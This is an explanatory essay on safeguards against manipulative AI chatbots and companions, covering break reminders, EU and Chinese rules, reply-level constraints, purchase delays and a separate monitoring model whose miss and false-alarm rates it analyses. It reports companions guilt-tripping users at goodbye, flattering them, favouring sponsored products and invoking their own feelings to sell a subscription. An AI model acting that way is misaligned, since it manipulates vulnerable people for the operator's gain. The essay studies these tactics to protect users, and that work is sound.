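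Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may not even weaken their attachment to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human. Many confide in a chatbot because, not being human, it won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to increase closeness. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment. It could also make an isolated person feel lonelier and, in the most extreme case, encourage suicidal thoughts about joining the companion in its own reality. These arguments draw on related research, not on a trial of reminders. They also concern reminders that the chatbot isn't human, so a plain suggestion to take a break might avoid the problem.

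Elapsed time is also a crude guide to when a pop-up should appear. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot and how their behaviour changes over time may indicate dependence better than session length does. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings more when the warnings interrupted a task than when they came at a less demanding moment. An hourly pop-up will often interrupt users mid-thought, and those who see it every day may learn to dismiss it. Waiting for a natural pause would probably work better.

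Some companions also make it hard to leave. In an experiment with 1,161 people, reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a chatbot answered some users' goodbyes with lines such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described similar behaviour in their own companions. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Such requests could feel unnatural, but users still found themselves comforting the AI.

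A single message like that could undo a break reminder, so rules about how a companion responds to a goodbye may matter more than the reminder. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studied teenagers, recommends letting conversations end naturally and having the AI express no jealousy, neediness or distress when users leave. According to Latham & Watkins, China's rules require providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit, and forbid them to obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. Such rules help people who have already decided to leave and place almost no burden on anyone else.

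The break might restore some scrutiny if people take it. In Albarracin and Wyer's newsletter experiments, distraction narrowed the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments when readers had five minutes, but not when they had ten. Researchers could test the break by adding two groups to the two-hour evaluation, one that takes a ten-minute break just before the late message and one that sees only a pop-up.

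### Disclosure and prohibition in European law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it, unless this is obvious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label of this kind and found that it did not reduce persuasion, whereas disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved it. Of the people who had seen no label, 29.5% later remembered seeing one, which is further evidence that the label adds little.

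Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest adding a duty to disclose intent, modelled on the EU's rules for political advertising. Those rules make advertisers name their sponsors and explain how they target people, but they do not cover chatbots. A company can still misstate its purpose, so the researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also tested disclosing the purpose, the method and the order to conceal it only as a package, so their results can't show which part worked. Disclosing intent might also hurt a campaign, because people who saw the disclosure considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

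Disclosures would be difficult to time in a long conversation. An assistant that spends an evening helping a user compare flats has no single persuasive purpose to disclose at the start. If a bus company pays for the assistant to mention free buses, the disclosure should appear beside that remark, so the user can connect the two.

Article 5 of the same law, which has applied since February 2025, bans some systems outright. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four further conditions hold:

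- the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
- that decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers AI that distorts behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

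The conditions leave out most of the persuasion that researchers have studied. A chatbot that makes an accurate but one-sided case for free buses would probably not count as deceptive, and buying an unnecessary subscription might not count as significant harm. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, though some lonely people would qualify because of their age or circumstances.

China's rules have a lower threshold for AI companions. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) says that providers may not, among other things, "excessively cater to users" or use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions. But the fines are small. Latham & Watkins puts them at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations, or up to about $30,000 for those that harm people's life or health. Authorities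 can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a more serious threat than the fines.

### Changes to the chatbot's replies

Safeguards built into a chatbot's replies can protect an absorbed user who would not notice a warning banner. The best supported is an instruction to use only accurate arguments. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, this instruction reduced a chatbot's success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, and the chatbot still corrected such theories almost as well as before. The instruction should protect a user as well after two hours as in the first minute if the model keeps following it, but short experiments cannot show whether it does. It blocks little useful advice. Its main weaknesses are that a dishonest operator can leave it out and that true statements can still mislead when someone selects them to fit a conclusion.

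Presenting opposing arguments addresses this selective use of evidence. A chatbot that lists cities where traffic fell after buses became free would also have to mention cities where it didn't. In the test where Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media, those given a one-sided case ended up with measurably different attitudes from those given a balanced account. But a persuader who chooses the opposing arguments can pick weak ones and refute them. Inoculation works this way, and it could make the user more resistant to better objections later. An independent source of objections would therefore be safer than the chatbot's own selection. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead when the evidence strongly favors one.

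Shorter and slower replies give people less to absorb and more time to think. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limiting the AI's replies to human length and speed removed its advantage over the debaters. However, people also felt they learned less, and the limit held back sound information along with unsound. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together, for example, needs a full answer quickly. A general speed limit is hard to justify on this evidence, but a short reply with the option to ask for more would let users choose how much to read.

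Verification prompts make checking easier without changing the content. The health-assistant study that McVerry describes tested both an optional verification button and one that people had to click before they could proceed. Users who verified the information were less likely to accept false claims. With the compulsory version, an absorbed user doesn't have to remember to check, but the click could become automatic with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link beside the bus figure that opens the original traffic survey is therefore more promising than a line of text telling people to check important facts. The link will fail if the source is misleading or if the persuader controls what it opens.

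Making chatbots less sycophantic is meant to keep users from becoming entrenched in their mistakes and increasingly reliant on the chatbot. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, participants who considered themselves dependent on AI reported that validation somewhat increased their use, while the others reported little effect. But the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that adding some disagreement may help people's judgment more than removing flattery does. Not everyone wants disagreement after a bad day, so a setting could let people choose between being comforted and being challenged, although those who most need a challenge may never select it.

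### A delay before acting

In a trial of 6,474 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. More than 60% followed even high-stakes recommendations. Much of that advice may have been good, but when it isn't, a delay before an important decision gives people a chance to leave the conversation, recover from a passing mood and ask someone else.

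US consumer law already uses this idea in a federal rule that lets buyers cancel many door-to-door sales within three business days. The closest experimental evidence comes from computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe interfaces that temporarily blocked a risky action and made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

A delay is a limited safeguard because it adds no new information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month, so waiting a day would leave most of that effect in place. A delay should work best against choices that depend on the mood or momentum of the conversation. It can do harm when a fare is about to rise or someone needs medical care, so it suits large, non-urgent purchases and commitments that are hard to reverse. People could set the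 waiting time themselves before they start chatting.

### Assistants that monitor the conversation

A monitoring assistant tries to warn people only when something is wrong. AI Watchdog, the animated dog from the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, works in three steps. After each exchange, the software sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, Llama 3.3. That model checks them against definitions of five tactics:

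- hollow flattery;
- warmer or longer descriptions of a favoured brand;
- claims to human feelings or memories;
- slipping in a topic that the user never raised;
- encouraging harmful behaviour or stating falsehoods.

If it finds one, the dog barks, and a note appears with the name of the suspected tactic and a question based on the conversation. The chatbot's reply doesn't change, and the user can dismiss the note.

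The clearest effect was on the choice of hotel. The chatbot favoured a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price, and half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable alerts. Alerts that required a written answer did not reliably help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may compete for the attention people need to examine the message, but they did not measure attention. The dismissable alerts did not make people more aware of manipulation, so they may have worked as a simple cue to choose the other option, which would protect people only as long as the monitor is right.

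The monitor was often wrong. In the group with dismissable alerts, each person saw 28 replies, ten of which followed a manipulative script. On average, the monitor missed about 1.3 of those ten and raised about four false alarms on the other 18. Roughly a third of its alarms were therefore false, even though the researchers had deliberately included many manipulative replies. Human coders found unscripted manipulation in only about 2% of the ordinary replies, so most of the alarms on those replies were indeed mistakes.

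In everyday use, a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct. Suppose one reply in a hundred is manipulative and the error rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 replies, the monitor would catch about nine of the ten manipulative ones and raise about 224 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, and users would have good reason to ignore them. A monitor that acts only at important moments, such as a purchase, would raise far fewer alarms.

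A test in people's own chats would show more about ordinary use, and *Safety Nudges* (2026) came closer to that. Its participants installed a browser extension that displayed warnings about risks while they used ChatGPT or Claude. But everyone used the chatbots without warnings first, so any change in behaviour could have come from different tasks or from knowing that researchers were studying chatbot risks. The paper therefore describes the changes without attributing them to the warnings.

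Monitoring reduces privacy too, because the monitor has to read every message. In a survey cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. A monitor could also identify which users are easiest to influence, or steer them itself. Poonsiriwong's team therefore recommends running it on the user's own device and having outsiders audit it, although their prototype sent conversations to a model they hosted.

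### A purchase offer after 90 minutes

Suppose a man has spent 90 minutes telling an AI companion about a lonely week. The companion then offers him a yearly plan for $120 and says it couldn't bear to lose its memories of him.

| When | Measure | Likely effect on the purchase | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Notice that the companion is an AI | Very little, since he knows | Experiments on persuasion found no effect of such labels |
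| After 60 minutes | Optional break reminder | Little unless he stops | No trial on scrutiny or purchases |
| Before the offer | Ban on false claims and appeals to the companion's feelings | Removes the remark about its memories | Good for accuracy in other settings, untested for emotional appeals |
| With the offer | Disclosure that the company told the companion to sell the plan | Probably modest | Halved political persuasion, but had no clear effect on book choices |
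| With the offer | Alert from an independent monitor | Possibly substantial | Small studies with hypothetical decisions |
| After he accepts | One-day wait before payment | Lets him reconsider outside the chat | Indirect |
| After two or three hours | Reminders under the Chinese and American rules | None, because he has already paid | – |

The reminders required by law would come at least half an hour too late. China's ban on emotional manipulation might cover the companion's remark, but a regulator would have to show that buying the plan was an unreasonable decision that harmed his interests. Spending $120 would probably not count as significant harm under Article 5 of the EU AI Act, unless the companion kept selling him things or he could not afford them. A child would have more protection in China, where Latham & Watkins report that providers may not offer virtual partners to minors and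 must let parents restrict spending.

Taking the sale out of the conversation is not in the table, but it has better evidence behind it than most of the measures listed there. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, replacing the promoting chatbot with an ordinary search page reduced sponsored choices far more than labelling the books did. The companion could tell the man that paid plans exist and leave the price, the terms and the payment to a separate page, with a day's wait before the charge. He could still buy the plan. A company might resist this change because, as the same result shows, the conversation produces sales.
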